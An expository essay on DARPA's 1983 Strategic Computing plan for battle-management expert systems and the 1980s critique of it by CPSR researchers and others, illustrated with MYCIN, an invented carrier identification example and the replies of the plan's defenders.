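# The 1980s critique of battle-management AI: expert systems and unreliable battlefield data

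## Expert systems and the Pentagon's battle-management plan of 1983

Battle management means assessing a battle, generating and comparing options, issuing plans and monitoring how forces carry them out. In the early 1980s, computers helped military staffs with this work mostly by storing and displaying information. In October 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US Department of Defense, proposed that computers should also help with the judgement. Its plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), relied on expert systems, which are programs that draw conclusions by applying if-then rules taken from human specialists. The plan launched the Strategic Computing Program, a ten-year effort to develop machine intelligence and demonstrate it in military applications. Some computer scientists objected because they expected such programs to fail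 when battlefield information was missing, contradictory or unforeseen.

Both the hope and the objections depend on how an expert system gets from a fact to a conclusion.

### How an expert system works

An expert system keeps its facts, its rules and its reasoning procedure separate. It stores the facts in a working memory, which changes as reports come in, and the rules in a rule base. The inference engine matches rules to known facts and draws conclusions.

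*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that shares its title with DARPA's plan, traces the expert-system design to the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum at Stanford University in the 1960s. His team interviewed the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the chemist Carl Djerassi about how they identified molecules from laboratory measurements, and turned their answers into rules. The program they built, DENDRAL, is widely regarded as the first expert system. Feigenbaum drew from it what he called "the knowledge principle", that a program's success depends mainly on the amount and quality of its expert knowledge and less on its reasoning procedure.

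MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infectious diseases, stored such knowledge as rules. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives a typical one. If an organism is gram-negative (a result from a standard staining test), rod-shaped and anaerobic, there is suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.6, that it belongs to the group *Bacteroides*. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a specialist's judgment of how strongly evidence counts for or against a conclusion, on a scale from -1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Certainty factors look like probabilities, but van Melle describes them as only informally based on probability theory.

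The engine works in a repeating loop. Fischler and Firschein, in *Expert/Knowledge-based Systems*, a textbook chapter, call it the "recognize-act" cycle and divide it into four steps:

1. **Selection.** The engine determines which rules and which facts to consider in this cycle.
2. **Matching.** It compares the if-part of each of those rules with the facts in working memory.
3. **Scheduling.** Where several rules match, it settles which may act and in what order. It might follow the order of a list, or put specific rules before general ones.
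4. **Execution.** The chosen rules "fire", meaning that the engine carries out their then-parts. Often this adds a new conclusion to working memory.

Then the loop starts again with the enlarged set of facts.

In an ordinary program, the programmer fixes the sequence of steps beforehand. In an expert system, the contents of working memory determine which step comes next, so one new report can redirect the whole computation within a single cycle. Fischler and Firschein point out that this takes extra computing time, because the engine has to re-evaluate the situation on every pass. The extra time becomes important once there are thousands of rules.

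An inference engine can also work backward from a question to the facts needed to answer it, which is called backward chaining. MYCIN started with a question, such as the identity of an organism, looked for rules whose conclusions would answer it, and prompted the doctor for facts it could not deduce. Forward chaining, which works from facts to conclusions, better suits a ship whose sensors produce new reports whether or not anyone has asked a question.

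### An aircraft approaches a carrier

A small invented case makes the cycle concrete. A carrier's radar picks up an aircraft that nobody has identified. The ship sends an IFF signal. IFF stands for identification friend or foe, and it is a radio query that a friendly or civil aircraft's transponder should answer. The ship's expert system has three rules:

- **Rule 1.** If the aircraft is closing on the carrier and gives no IFF reply, that counts 0.8 for "hostile".
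- **Rule 2.** If the aircraft is on a published air route, that counts 0.6 against "hostile".
- **Rule 3.** If belief in "hostile" exceeds 0.4 and the aircraft is within 50 km, alert the commander.

Suppose the facts are complete and consistent, and the crew is certain of them. The aircraft is closing, has not answered the IFF query, is well away from every published route, and is 40 km out.

In the first cycle the engine checks all three rules, and only Rule 1 matches. The aircraft is off the air routes, so Rule 2 does not match, nor does Rule 3, because working memory does not yet contain an entry on whether the aircraft is hostile. So Rule 1 fires and adds "hostile, 0.8" to working memory.

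In the second cycle, Rule 3 matches because 0.8 is more than 0.4 and 40 km is less than 50 km. It fires and alerts the commander. Rule 1 still matches, but the engine must not fire it again on the same facts, because that would count one piece of evidence twice. In the third cycle, no rule is left to fire, so the engine waits for the next report.

Rules 1 and 3 do not refer to each other. Rule 1 stores a conclusion in working memory, and Rule 3 reads it from there. A specialist can therefore write a fourth rule without knowing where in the program it will run, which was a large part of the method's appeal.

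The same arrangement lets the program explain to the commander why the alarm went off. It can show that Rule 3 fired because belief stood at 0.8 and the range was 40 km, and that the 0.8 came from Rule 1. MYCIN's users could get this kind of trace by typing WHY or HOW. The trace is useful but shallow. Fischler and Firschein note that such an explanation shows only what part the data and the rules played in the computation. The commander learns that silence on IFF counted 0.8 towards "hostile", but not whether the specialist who chose that number, probably in peacetime, chose well.

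### What DARPA proposed

By 1983 expert systems had begun to make money. Roland and Shiman describe XCON, a program for configuring computers to customers' orders, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation received in 1980. By the mid-1980s the company estimated that XCON saved it $40 million a year. Japan had announced its Fifth Generation Project to build intelligent computers, and American computer scientists worried about falling behind.

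Officials at DARPA disagreed about how to use this opening. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, wanted a broad research programme in chips, computer designs and artificial intelligence, and expected military uses to follow from it. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, did not think he could sell that to Congress and wanted named military products with dates. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Cooper asked Clinton Kelly, an engineer and DARPA programme manager, to help define them. When Kahn went into hospital in September 1983, Cooper had the computer scientist Lynn Conway lead a rewrite of the plan around the military applications. Roland and Shiman report that Kahn found the new version "inflammatory" and supplied the timetables Cooper wanted on condition that the document carry no author's name.

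The battle-management proposal was partly a sales document, and its most ambitious passages describe what DARPA's director thought Congress and the armed services would pay for. Its technical estimates were not necessarily wrong, because Kahn gathered the forecasts behind the timetables from specialists around the country, whom he told to be ambitious but realistic. But the plan included the carrier system as a research goal, and nobody had yet worked out a design for it.

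DARPA put the cost at about $600 million over the first five years, beginning with $50 million in fiscal year 1984 and rising to $150 million in 1986. The plan had three applications, one for each of the main services. The Army's was an autonomous land vehicle that could drive up to 50 km cross-country on reconnaissance. The Air Force's was a "pilot's associate", a cockpit assistant that would take over lesser chores and advise on tactics. The Navy's was a battle-management system for a carrier battle group (an aircraft carrier and its escorts).

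The naval system was to do the following:

1. Display a detailed picture of the battle area, including enemy forces, the fleet's own forces, electronic warfare and the weather.
2. Generate hypotheses about what the enemy intended, rank them by likelihood and explain the ranking.
3. Generate courses of action, which are candidate plans to put before the commander.
4. Run a very fast rule-based simulation of each course of action to project its likely outcome.
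5. Compare the outcomes by such criteria as protecting the fleet, damaging the enemy and keeping to the rules of engagement.
6. Write and distribute the operation plan once the commander had chosen.
7. Check events against the simulation's forecast, and identify when the fleet needed a new plan.
8. Modify its own expert system after each phase of the fighting, in the light of the results.

The three-rule example above covers a corner of step 1. Steps 2 and 4 are a harder kind of problem, since they need rules about how an opponent thinks and how a battle will unfold. Later steps also depend on earlier ones, so if the picture in step 1 is wrong, the engine ranks enemy intentions on a false basis, simulates the wrong battle and recommends a plan for it. Step 8 required a system that learns from experience, and such systems barely existed. Elsewhere in the plan, DARPA treated them as a future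 extension of work on information fusion, or data fusion (combining reports from several sensors or sources into one picture), which it described as still at an early stage. DARPA acknowledged that no existing system directly helped a commander to generate options or assess uncertainty.

In this scheme the commander still made the central decision, choosing among the options. DARPA said defence against nuclear missiles might be an exception, because it would leave so little time that the military would probably have to rely almost completely on automated systems. President Reagan had announced such a defence in March 1983, and it became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). DARPA expected much of the carrier system's hardware and software to work for missile defence too, with different data.

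### Twenty thousand rules

DARPA estimated that the naval system would need some 20,000 rules and a processing speed of 10 billion instructions per second. Understanding the commander's English sentences would take about another billion instructions per second. Turning speech into words was a separate task, and DARPA estimated that its most ambitious speech recogniser, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, would need around 20 billion.

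Expert systems in 1983 had about 2,000 rules on average and fired 50 to 100 of them per second. The most powerful conventional computers ran 30 to 40 million instructions per second. DARPA was asking for ten times as many rules, on a machine at least 250 times as fast. It needed the speed because firing a single rule in the recognize-act cycle could take tens of thousands of instructions, and it expected that number to grow as situations became more complex.

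Planners in 1983 had good reason to expect faster machines, which did arrive, but writing the rules was a harder problem. Roland and Shiman report that MYCIN's first 475 rules took twenty person-years of work. At that rate, 20,000 rules would take more than 800 person-years. The comparison is crude, since MYCIN's builders were inventing their methods as they went and later teams could borrow them. But DARPA also considered getting knowledge out of experts and into a usable form the most time-consuming part of building an expert system, and it planned research on tools that would take in knowledge directly from specialists, texts and data.

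Another difficulty was that few officers in 1983 had fought a large modern carrier battle, so much of the knowledge for the rule base would have to come from exercises, doctrine and informed guesswork. MYCIN's developers, by contrast, could consult doctors who had treated many infections, and a laboratory could usually identify the organism infecting a patient.

### The radar that lost four aircraft

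DARPA's main argument for rules over ordinary software was a story about a radar. In a recent conflict, which DARPA did not name, one side had a radar that acquired and tracked aircraft automatically and was designed to follow every manoeuvre and ignore decoys. The other side owned the same radar and found a way to beat it. Its aircraft approached in groups of four and, as they came over the horizon, split off rapidly in four directions. The radar jittered around the central point between them until it had lost all four.

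The solution was logically simple, but the crews at the radar sites had no way to put it into the machine. They could only recognise and diagnose the problem. Engineers at home then recreated the situation, wrote and evaluated new software, and had it flown out to the radars, which took several days even as a crash programme.

DARPA concluded that military computers needed knowledge that "can be changed quickly to cope with changes in the environment". An expert system seemed to offer that. If an enemy learned to send attackers down published air routes, Rule 2 would work in the enemy's favour. An officer could then delete it, or cut its weight from 0.6 to 0.1, without changing Rules 1 and 3. In conventional software, the same assumption might be spread over many lines of code, and a programmer would have to change it.

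The evidence from MYCIN partly supports this. Van Melle reports that its builders could add, delete or modify single rules without drastically affecting the program's overall performance. But MYCIN had about 500 rules, and its results do not show that the same would be true of a system with 20,000. Fischler and Firschein add that practical expert systems often depart from the pure form, for instance by tagging rules so that they apply only at certain stages of a problem, and that each departure makes the system less modular.

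Rules that are written separately can still affect each other's results. Deleting Rule 2 takes a minute, but it leaves nothing in the rule base that counts in favour of an airliner whose transponder has failed. Finding such side effects takes longer, and the engineers in the radar story spent part of their several days on that kind of checking. An expert system would have shortened the programming, but somebody would still have had to notice that the radar was failing, work out why, and test the fix before trusting lives to it. DARPA's story makes a good case for software that people can alter in the field. It makes a weaker case for software that can handle surprises, since people handled the surprise in the story.

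### Uncertainty and deception in the plan itself

The plan's chapter on the military challenge is largely about the disorder of war. DARPA wrote that military situations were rapidly becoming less predictable, and that improved deception, countermeasures and camouflage made it harder to get vital information in time. It said current computers gave commanders only limited help because they responded poorly to unpredictable situations. This uncertainty was the reason for the programme. The critics who soon attacked the plan raised, to a surprising degree, the same problems that it had described.

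The disagreement was over the remedy. DARPA listed better handling of uncertain and missing data among the "opportunities for dramatic advances" in expert systems. Its goals were rule bases with 30,000 rules and inference methods that would still work when the rules were uncertain and the data incomplete or wrong. The research side of the programme was supposed to discover how to achieve these goals. The carrier system could not function without these advances, and Cooper, as the Good Science Project recounts, wanted the applications to start at roughly the same time as the research. According to Roland and Shiman, the trouble with that schedule was that the application designers had to begin before anyone could tell them when the new capabilities would arrive or what they would look like.

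## The critics' case against battle-management AI, and the replies

In 1984 Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman, three researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), published a short assessment of DARPA's plan. Ornstein was a computer engineer who had worked early in his career on SAGE, the American air-defence computer network of the 1950s. Smith was a computer scientist, and Suchman was an anthropologist who studied how people use machines. The article appeared first in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and then, in February 1985, in *Communications of the ACM*, the journal of the main American computing society. The magazine *Computers and People* reprinted the second version a few months later.

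All three belonged to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). According to Stanford University Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records, 1980-2007*, the group began in October 1981 as a discussion among Xerox and Stanford computer scientists on an electronic message system. Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, write that the members feared a computer failure or human error could start a nuclear war by accident. They modelled themselves on Physicians for Social Responsibility, a group of doctors who opposed nuclear war as professionals, and Smith became their first president. By 1988–89 they had 3,100 paying members in 21 chapters. Xerox PARC was a convenient base because people there could work on computing without pressure to apply for DARPA money.

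### What the assessment argued

Ornstein, Smith and Suchman objected specifically to automated decision making in critical military situations. DARPA hoped for reliable decisions in circumstances where the three thought there might be no way to get them, "with computers or with humans". They did not object to DARPA's research on chips and computer designs, or to military projects as such, and they called AI an important new technology.

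They described three trends that make such circumstances more common. Weapons are more powerful, so a mistake does more damage. Planning happens further from execution in time and distance, so commanders depend on large, indirect command and communication systems. Everything also moves faster, so a miscalculation can spread before anyone contains it.

The critics then restated DARPA's reasoning in plain English. Faster battles push armies to rely on computers, but current computers cannot handle the uncertainty, so armies have to rely on people. People cannot handle the complexity without computers, so armies need much better computers. The critics accepted most of this as a description of the problem but found no argument in the plan that better computers would solve it.

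The critics' main evidence came from the systems that warn the United States of a missile attack, which regularly gave false alarms. A moonrise caused one, and a flock of geese caused another. A failing chip once put random numbers into a message about how many missiles were on their way. Another time, an operator mounted a training tape on the wrong tape drive, and the system treated a simulated attack as real. A short account printed with Borenstein (1989), in *My life as a NATO collaborator*, dates a false alarm of this last kind to 9 November 1979. Fighters took off, and the nuclear alert lasted six minutes. Had it lasted one more minute, officers would have notified the president. The critics concluded that people with judgment and common sense had been the main safeguard against such failures, and that so far those people had always had enough time.

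None of these systems was an expert system, which limits what the examples can prove. The bad chip and the misplaced tape would have caused errors in any program that accepted its inputs as accurate. The moonrise is more relevant, because the program worked as intended but its designers had not considered the moon.

According to the assessment, people catch such errors by using common sense, and expert systems lacked "the common sense of even a small child". When you direct a friend to your house, for example, you do not give instructions for fallen trees, accidents or flat tyres. You assume the friend will cope by drawing on experience that neither of you could have named beforehand. The critics argued that this undermines any attempt to write common sense down, because nobody knows which knowledge a situation will call for until it arises.

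This directly contradicts DARPA's plan, which said that the methods for mechanising practical knowledge and common sense "have solidified and are now finding wide application". On this point the critics were closer to the truth. *Putting Knowledge to Work*, Time magazine's report on the expert-system business, describes Johan de Kleer, a Xerox designer who had spent ten years on a calculus for "common-sense physics". He wanted a diagnostic program with enough sense to tell whether it was looking at a broken video recorder or a broken computer, but such a program was still at least five years away.

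### The case in five premises

The assessment does not number its steps, and other critics supplied some of them. Put together, the case against battle-management expert systems runs like this:

1. Expert systems have succeeded only in narrow, well-understood domains.
2. A battle is not such a domain.
3. Reports from a battle are incomplete and contradictory, and the enemy falsifies some of them.
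4. When a situation falls outside its rules, an expert system still produces an answer, with no sign that the answer is worthless.
5. Modern war moves too fast for people to notice the error and correct it.

The critics conclude that commanders should not rely on battle-management AI for critical decisions. Some of their premises are empirical, so experience could overturn them. Others are at least partly conceptual. They follow from what a rule base is and would hold no matter how good the engineering became.

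**Premise 1** is empirical, and hardly anyone disputed that it held in the mid-1980s. *Mind Games*, Athanasiou's polemical essay on the AI business, lists the successes of the day as medical diagnosis, geological analysis, locomotive repair and computer configuration. All are highly technical, involve many facts and are far removed from the ambiguities of social life. Some of these successes had been exaggerated. PROSPECTOR, a program for geologists, was reputed to have discovered a molybdenum deposit, but Athanasiou cites *Fortune* magazine's correction that people made the initial discovery and the program later found more ore.

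DARPA's supporters could accept premise 1 and still expect the domains to widen. The premise describes what had worked by about 1985, and the purpose of a new research programme is to extend what works.

**Premise 2** is meant to rule this out. Athanasiou illustrates the difficulty with "scripts", the stored expectations that some AI programs used to interpret a familiar situation. A restaurant script covers sitting down, ordering, eating and paying. Once the program has identified the setting as a restaurant, the script removes most of the ambiguity. But the script doesn't help the program decide whether to go to a restaurant, or recognise one from the street. A commander's work is largely this kind of deciding and recognising. The staff may have good procedures for both an air raid and a feint, and the hard part is to know which one is under way.

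Some developers thought they could account for the relevant factors anyway. One of them, Bonissone, had built a battle program called Lotto at General Electric with Strategic Computing money. He told the Los Angeles Times (1985) that it could consider "almost everything that will have a bearing in a battle". The critics' conceptual reply is that nobody can check such a claim, because checking a list for omissions requires knowing what is missing. That seems right, but how often the omissions will matter is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the task. Tracking aircraft near a carrier is a narrower task than guessing an admiral's intentions, because the laws of physics limit how aircraft can move.

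**Premise 3** is empirical, and DARPA's supporters stated it as bluntly as its critics did. In 1984 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, studied military uses of the new computers. Two contributors to its report, Robert Everett and James Croke, considered what a program would need to locate enemy radars and command posts. They warned that much of the sensor data would be inaccurate or misinterpreted, and that deception could corrupt the rest.

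But human staffs also have to work with bad data, so the third premise counts against expert systems only if they handle it worse than people do. In a passage that Athanasiou quotes from its longer report on the programme, CPSR grants that AI programs are more flexible than ordinary ones. It says the hope that they could cope with uncertainty is understandable, "but it is wrong", because AI programs share the fundamental limits of all computer systems. That reason is insufficient. MYCIN's certainty factors were a method for reasoning from doubtful evidence, and whether such methods were good enough for a battle depends on how they work in detail.

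The conceptual argument is strongest on **Premise 4**. A fact that no rule mentions has no effect on an expert system's result. Suppose a damaged helicopter from an allied ship is heading for the carrier that uses the three-rule system. It has wounded men aboard and a dead transponder, and it is 40 km out, far from any air route. The system assigns "hostile, 0.8", alerts the commander and prints the same explanation as it would for an attacker. An officer who had heard about the wounded men would think of them at once, but the program has no way to represent that information. Engineers call this weakness brittleness, meaning that a system's performance drops sharply, often without warning, when it meets conditions that its builders did not plan for.

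Borenstein, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued more harshly that expert systems cannot detect even grotesque errors because they reason about objects "that they do not comprehend". Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist and AI pioneer who later became a critic of AI, cited a false alarm from the 1960s, when radar signals bounced off the moon and a computer reported a Soviet attack. According to Time, he believed that expert systems greatly magnify the potential for such errors.

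Still, "no sign" is too strong as a general claim about failures. Designers can write rules that detect odd inputs and call for help. Such rules catch only the kinds of odd input that someone anticipated, but those may be most of them. Only testing could show how many failures would still give no sign.

**Premise 5** is empirical, and whether it holds depends heavily on the weapon. Missile defence leaves minutes at best for a decision. In April 1984 Robert Cooper of DARPA and other officials told senators that lasers aimed at Soviet missiles during their launch might have to fire before the White House could decide, and perhaps on a computer's decision. Senator Joseph Biden asked what would happen if the president made a mistake. Cooper answered, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake." Ornstein, Smith and Suchman quote this exchange as proof that people close to the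 programme expected computers to correct human judgment. A staff planning the next day's air strikes from a carrier, however, would have hours to review the computer's suggestions.

The first three premises are reasons to expect the system to be wrong often, and the fourth and fifth are reasons why its errors would be dangerous. If the system reliably flagged unfamiliar cases, or if the commander had an hour to think, the critics could object only that its advice was mediocre. Their case is therefore strongest for missile defence and weaker for most of what DARPA wanted on the carrier. The assessment blurs this difference by describing the plan as promoting the view that machines could largely, if not totally, replace people in critical decisions, even though the naval system left the choice of a course of action to the commander.

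### The political objection

CPSR's members disagreed about what kind of argument to make. Finn and DuPont found that Suchman often led discussions on whether the group should call military computing wrong or just say that it would not work. Smith strongly favoured the technical argument, which had the advantage that computer scientists have special authority on whether a program will work but not on whether a war is just.

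A working program would answer the technical objection but not the political one, with which the assessment ends. It argues that the speed and complexity DARPA wanted computers to manage had come partly from earlier rounds of military technology, and that another round would probably make things worse because the underlying trouble was "a profoundly human political problem". Someone could accept this argument and still expect the carrier system to work perfectly, or support the arms build-up and think the software hopeless. David Parnas, who resigned from an advisory panel on missile-defence computing, made the technical case without sharing all of CPSR's objections to computers in nuclear weapons research.

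The assessment made another political complaint, about who would steer computer science. It objected to strict timetables and to the close tie between fundable research and military needs. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, Jacky (2023) looks back on two pieces that covered both the political and the technical criticisms. The first, in *The Atlantic* in June 1985, was in Jacky's view the earliest article in a popular publication to explain that software would be a serious problem for missile defence. The second, a chapter on the Strategic Computing Program in the 1987 collection *Computers in Battle*, credits DARPA with launching much of American computer science, then describes how a once benevolent sponsor of general research "became militant and politicized". The collection was well researched. As Jacky noted at the time, its chapter on nuclear weapons systems alone had more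 than 140 references, which Alan Borning and colleagues had gathered over about five years.

Military funding gave this complaint some force. Athanasiou cites Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which found that the Defense Department accounted for 54.8% of basic research in computer science in 1983, and 86.7% of applied research. He also lists the reasons left-leaning AI researchers gave for going along with the programme: they needed jobs, the military would get what it wanted anyway, and many of them did not think "this stuff" would work. If Athanasiou is right about the last reason, doubts like CPSR's were fairly common inside the laboratories, but most doubters kept quiet.

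Mark Stefik gave the fullest reply on this point. His *Strategic Computing at DARPA* (1985), a fifteen-page overview, appeared in *Communications of the ACM* five months after the journal published the critics' article. It sets the programme in the history of DARPA, which had usually spent about 10 percent of its budget on computer science. This modest share still made DARPA the largest single source of funds for American computer science, and the agency had paid for many influential university projects. Finn and DuPont cite Stefik for the supporters' hope that the programme could change computer science research for generations.

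The strongest form of this reply is that the programme could be worth the money even if the carrier system failed. Faster machines and better methods for vision or speech would still be useful, and DARPA had a record of producing such things. This defends the research, but it does not rebut any of the five premises, which are objections to relying on the results. Jacky also charged that DARPA had changed, and if so, its record is a weaker guide to what it would do next.

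John McCarthy, a founder of AI at Stanford, took a different approach in a short note from December 1984. *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility* (1984) used the critics' own name as its title and proposed an organisation that might share the name and promote useful applications of computers. One of his modest examples was a database with enough personal detail to expose people who practised medicine or law on bogus degrees. McCarthy thought that most organisations used computers to do their old work more cheaply, and that public bodies were especially complacent.

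The note offers a rival idea of responsibility, in which a profession that only warns people about computers also does harm by leaving good uses undeveloped. It does not discuss weapons or reply to the assessment. Its point is fair for the profession as a whole but has less force for battle management, where the critics thought the worst outcome was an accidental nuclear war. McCarthy's views on the technical question were less helpful to DARPA, since he too thought that expert systems lacked common sense.

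### Replies to the technical case

DARPA's best technical reply was already in its plan, which expected officers to change an expert system's rules as the enemy changed tactics. DARPA had used its radar story to make this point. The critics treated an expert system as fixed once its designers finished it. DARPA also planned to make the knowledge bases of its cockpit assistants easy to update, and to have the assistants automatically share some of what they learned. On this view, nobody has to foresee everything, provided a fleet can survive the first surprise and be ready for the second.

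This is a good answer to premise 2 in a war that lasts months. It does little to answer premises 4 and 5, because the first surprise still arrives without warning, and a nuclear exchange might not include a second. Experience also weakened the claim that rules are easy to revise. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, concludes that expert systems could handle only tightly defined inputs and were difficult to update and maintain.

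A more cautious defence came from the task force that Everett and Croke had advised. Joshua Lederberg, the geneticist whose knowledge had gone into DENDRAL, chaired it and Cooper sponsored it, so it was unlikely to be hostile. The Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984) calls DARPA "absolutely right" to organise its research around three specific military problems. But it concedes that the domains of expert systems were "quite narrow today" and that nobody knew exactly how to fuse reports into an understanding of a changing battle. Computer scientists could handle "primitive toy problems" of that sort, but moving from a demonstration to an interesting real problem was hard.

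The task force illustrated the gap with rough figures. A laboratory demonstration might use a database of 10,000 items and 100 rules, and take a day to answer. A life-or-death application would need 10 million items, 10,000 rules and an answer in one second. Until recently, rules had cost about $1,000 each to build. At that price, DARPA's 20,000 rules would cost about $20 million, which was affordable within a $600 million programme. The task force was more worried that building the rules required "a full rational understanding of the human behavior whose emulation is sought".

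The reply to the critics proposed starting small. It said that the plan would produce demonstrations of technology, and that working military systems would need the active involvement of the armed services. It described computers as "decision-aids, not weapons", which should develop alongside the judgment of their users. Banks, for example, first used computers to do clerks' arithmetic, and the machines transformed the business only later.

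In an appendix to the Defense Science Board report, the retired general John Cushman applied this approach to the military. He cited two successes, SAGE and the computer system aboard the carrier *Carl Vinson*. In both cases, technicians had worked closely with the crews, and the systems had grown step by step. He thought field commanders should first automate simple tasks that sergeants were doing.

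Cushman also addressed a problem the critics had largely missed, the shortage of officers with experience of modern battle. He wrote that there were "no real experts" in combined air, land and sea warfare. He proposed that officers fight realistic simulated battles until some became reliably good at it. Technicians would then question the winners and turn their knowledge into rules.

This is an ingenious way around premise 1, since it tries to create the missing expertise. But officers learn from a simulated enemy that behaves as the simulation's designers expect. If the designers never thought of four aircraft splitting up over the horizon, the officers will not learn to expect it and the rules will not cover it. The incremental approach is a stronger reply because it accepts premises 1 and 2 and limits the programs to narrow parts of a battle. It also gives up much of what DARPA had advertised,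 at least for the first years.

### Commanders also make mistakes

The strongest reply to the critics is that the carrier system only has to improve on the decisions a commander makes without it. That commander already works under pressure with missing and deceptive reports, and already makes mistakes. DARPA said that incoming data regularly overwhelmed pilots and that staffs had more options than they could examine. As an adviser, the system does not need common sense of its own if the commander supplies it. The critics' own evidence supports this reply, since a human operator mounted the training tape, and they allow in their central claim that people too might be unable to decide reliably in such conditions.

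This reply works only if the commander remains a real check on the program, and Borenstein doubted that this would last. In September 1987, at a NATO workshop in Berchtesgaden on how people use command-and-control computers, he sat on a panel about built-in help and training, where some participants wanted expert systems to advise the operators. Borenstein imagined an operator with seconds to respond who presses the HELP button and reads a recommendation to press the red button. If people always follow such advice, he argued, the loop is closed "almost as effectively as if humans weren't involved".

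Borenstein's argument is a thought experiment, and what he heard at the workshop both supports and weakens it. Laurie Wing, a retired air commodore of the Royal Air Force, told him that most senior officers deeply distrusted their computers and were reluctant to rely on them in a crisis. But those computers required strings of cryptic codes for even the simplest question, and Borenstein feared that friendlier software would erode the distrust. Designers were already trying to reduce users' resistance. Athanasiou reports that MYCIN used the phrase "you taught me" whenever it referred to its rules, to overcome doctors' resistance, and that a system for managing tank warfare in Europe used the same phrase.

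Winograd raises a related danger in Time, where he says that perhaps the most "subtle and dangerous consequence" of expert systems is that they isolate experts from the unforeseen results of their decisions. On the carrier, the specialist who decided that silence on IFF counts 0.8 towards "hostile" is not on the bridge when the helicopter appears, and may never hear about it. The commander is there but did not choose the number. An officer who makes the whole judgment alone may well get it wrong, but knows how uncertain it was and sees the result. A shared rule base can also repeat one specialist's mistake on every ship in the fleet, whereas officers who judge for themselves will not all make the same mistake.

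The advisory reply therefore weakens the critics' conclusion but does not refute it. The key question is whether a commander makes fewer serious mistakes with the system than without it, and neither side had trials to settle that. The answer could easily differ between a staff with an afternoon to plan and a watch officer with thirty seconds to decide.

The NATO panel still had to produce a report. Borenstein recalls that one civilian contractor admitted his AI help system was probably more likely than a conventional one to cause a catastrophe, "if you were interested in that sort of question". The military officers insisted on discussing even very unlikely failures. But many of the civilians, including academics, worked on AI projects and did not want the final report to denounce the field. The panel agreed to say that AI was not "yet" ready for these systems and to recommend more money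 for research.

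## Situations the rules did not foresee

The AI pioneer John McCarthy argued in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) that expert systems are brittle because they lack common sense. They are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind, and they usually don't recognise their own limitations. His main example is the medical program MYCIN.

### The cholera patient

If a doctor tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommends two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic, and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but as McCarthy points out, the patient would most likely be dead long before that. Cholera kills by draining the body of fluid, sometimes within hours, and the urgent treatment is to replace the water and salts.

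The program has not malfunctioned, since the drug it returns does work against the organism the doctor named. But MYCIN's designers built it for blood infections and meningitis, and it can hold information only about such things as bacteria, symptoms, tests, antibiotics and treatments, not about illness or death. It therefore lacks the terms needed for a rule saying that this patient will die before the drug works.

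The doctors who supplied MYCIN's rules had thought about what each treatment does to a patient. McCarthy's *Common Sense Knowledge* (1984), part of the same lecture, explains that the program kept only the treatment they recommended for each set of answers, so it cannot predict what will happen if the patient gets penicillin. Adding a forecast would not be simple, because the drug kills bacteria while the patient is losing fluid, and McCarthy knew of no convenient way to express common-sense knowledge about events that overlap in time. DARPA wanted its carrier system to forecast the outcome of every candidate plan in a naval battle, where nearly everything overlaps.

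A specialist remembers both a conclusion and the reason for it, and can use the reason to tell when the conclusion doesn't apply. Rules mostly leave out the reason. People know that colliding objects often make a noise, and they use this fact to make noises, avoid them, explain them, or predict that a dog will hear an intruder on the gravel. McCarthy argues that a rule holds the fact only as a step in one procedure. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) make a similar point about payroll software, which contains a good deal of tax knowledge but cannot give tax advice until a programmer recodes that knowledge.

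MYCIN's builders, Bruce Buchanan and Ted Shortliffe, saw the problem too. Fikes and Garvey (2020), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, quote their observation that a program with only uniform rules cannot distinguish a chance association from a cause or a definition. On the carrier, the specialist may have given silence on IFF a weight of 0.8 because airliners nearly always answer. The specialist would drop that figure at once on hearing that lightning had struck an airliner nearby. The program stores the 0.8 without the reason for it, so the news would not change the figure.

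MYCIN did have one check for unfamiliar input. When a doctor entered a bacterium that its builders had not included, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, it returned "unrecognized response". The check could not detect an unfamiliar situation described in familiar words, as with the cholera patient. A carrier system with the same check would flag a new type of aircraft but miss a familiar type behaving oddly for a new reason.

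McCarthy thought MYCIN could still be useful. Used as intended, it scored as well as experts in bacterial diseases, and he expected the doctor to supply the common sense. He thought it unclear whether the program needed any of its own. Relying on the user's common sense is harder to defend on a carrier. A doctor can see that the patient has severe diarrhoea, evidence MYCIN never received, but a watch officer may have only a symbol on a screen, based on the same radar track and unanswered IFF query that caused the program's error.

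### An airliner off its route

The system might apply the three air-contact rules to an airliner that has left its published route to fly around a thunderstorm. Lightning has knocked out the airliner's transponder, and its detour has it heading toward the carrier, 38 km away.

Rule 1 again records "hostile, 0.8", and Rule 3 alerts the commander. Rule 2, the only one that could have helped the airliner, does not match because the aircraft is off its route.

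As with the damaged helicopter, working memory holds the same entries as it would for an attacking bomber, and it lacks the facts that would distinguish the two aircraft (the storm, the airline's timetable, a steady airliner's speed). The engine also never tests whether its rules cover the case. It would stop if no rule matched, and a designer could treat that as a crude warning, but Rule 1 is so general that it matches almost any silent aircraft that comes closer. Broad rules let a system reach a conclusion in more situations, which makes this warning rarer.

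*Rand's Experience in Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Military-Political War Gaming* (Davis, 1984) describes an early war-gaming program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that works for the US military. The program's "Red Agent" made decisions for the Soviet side. The program described each situation by its position on fifteen scales, such as the location and level of the conflict. Its builders had prescribed actions for a fairly small number of positions. In a new situation, the program took the action prescribed for the nearest of those positions.

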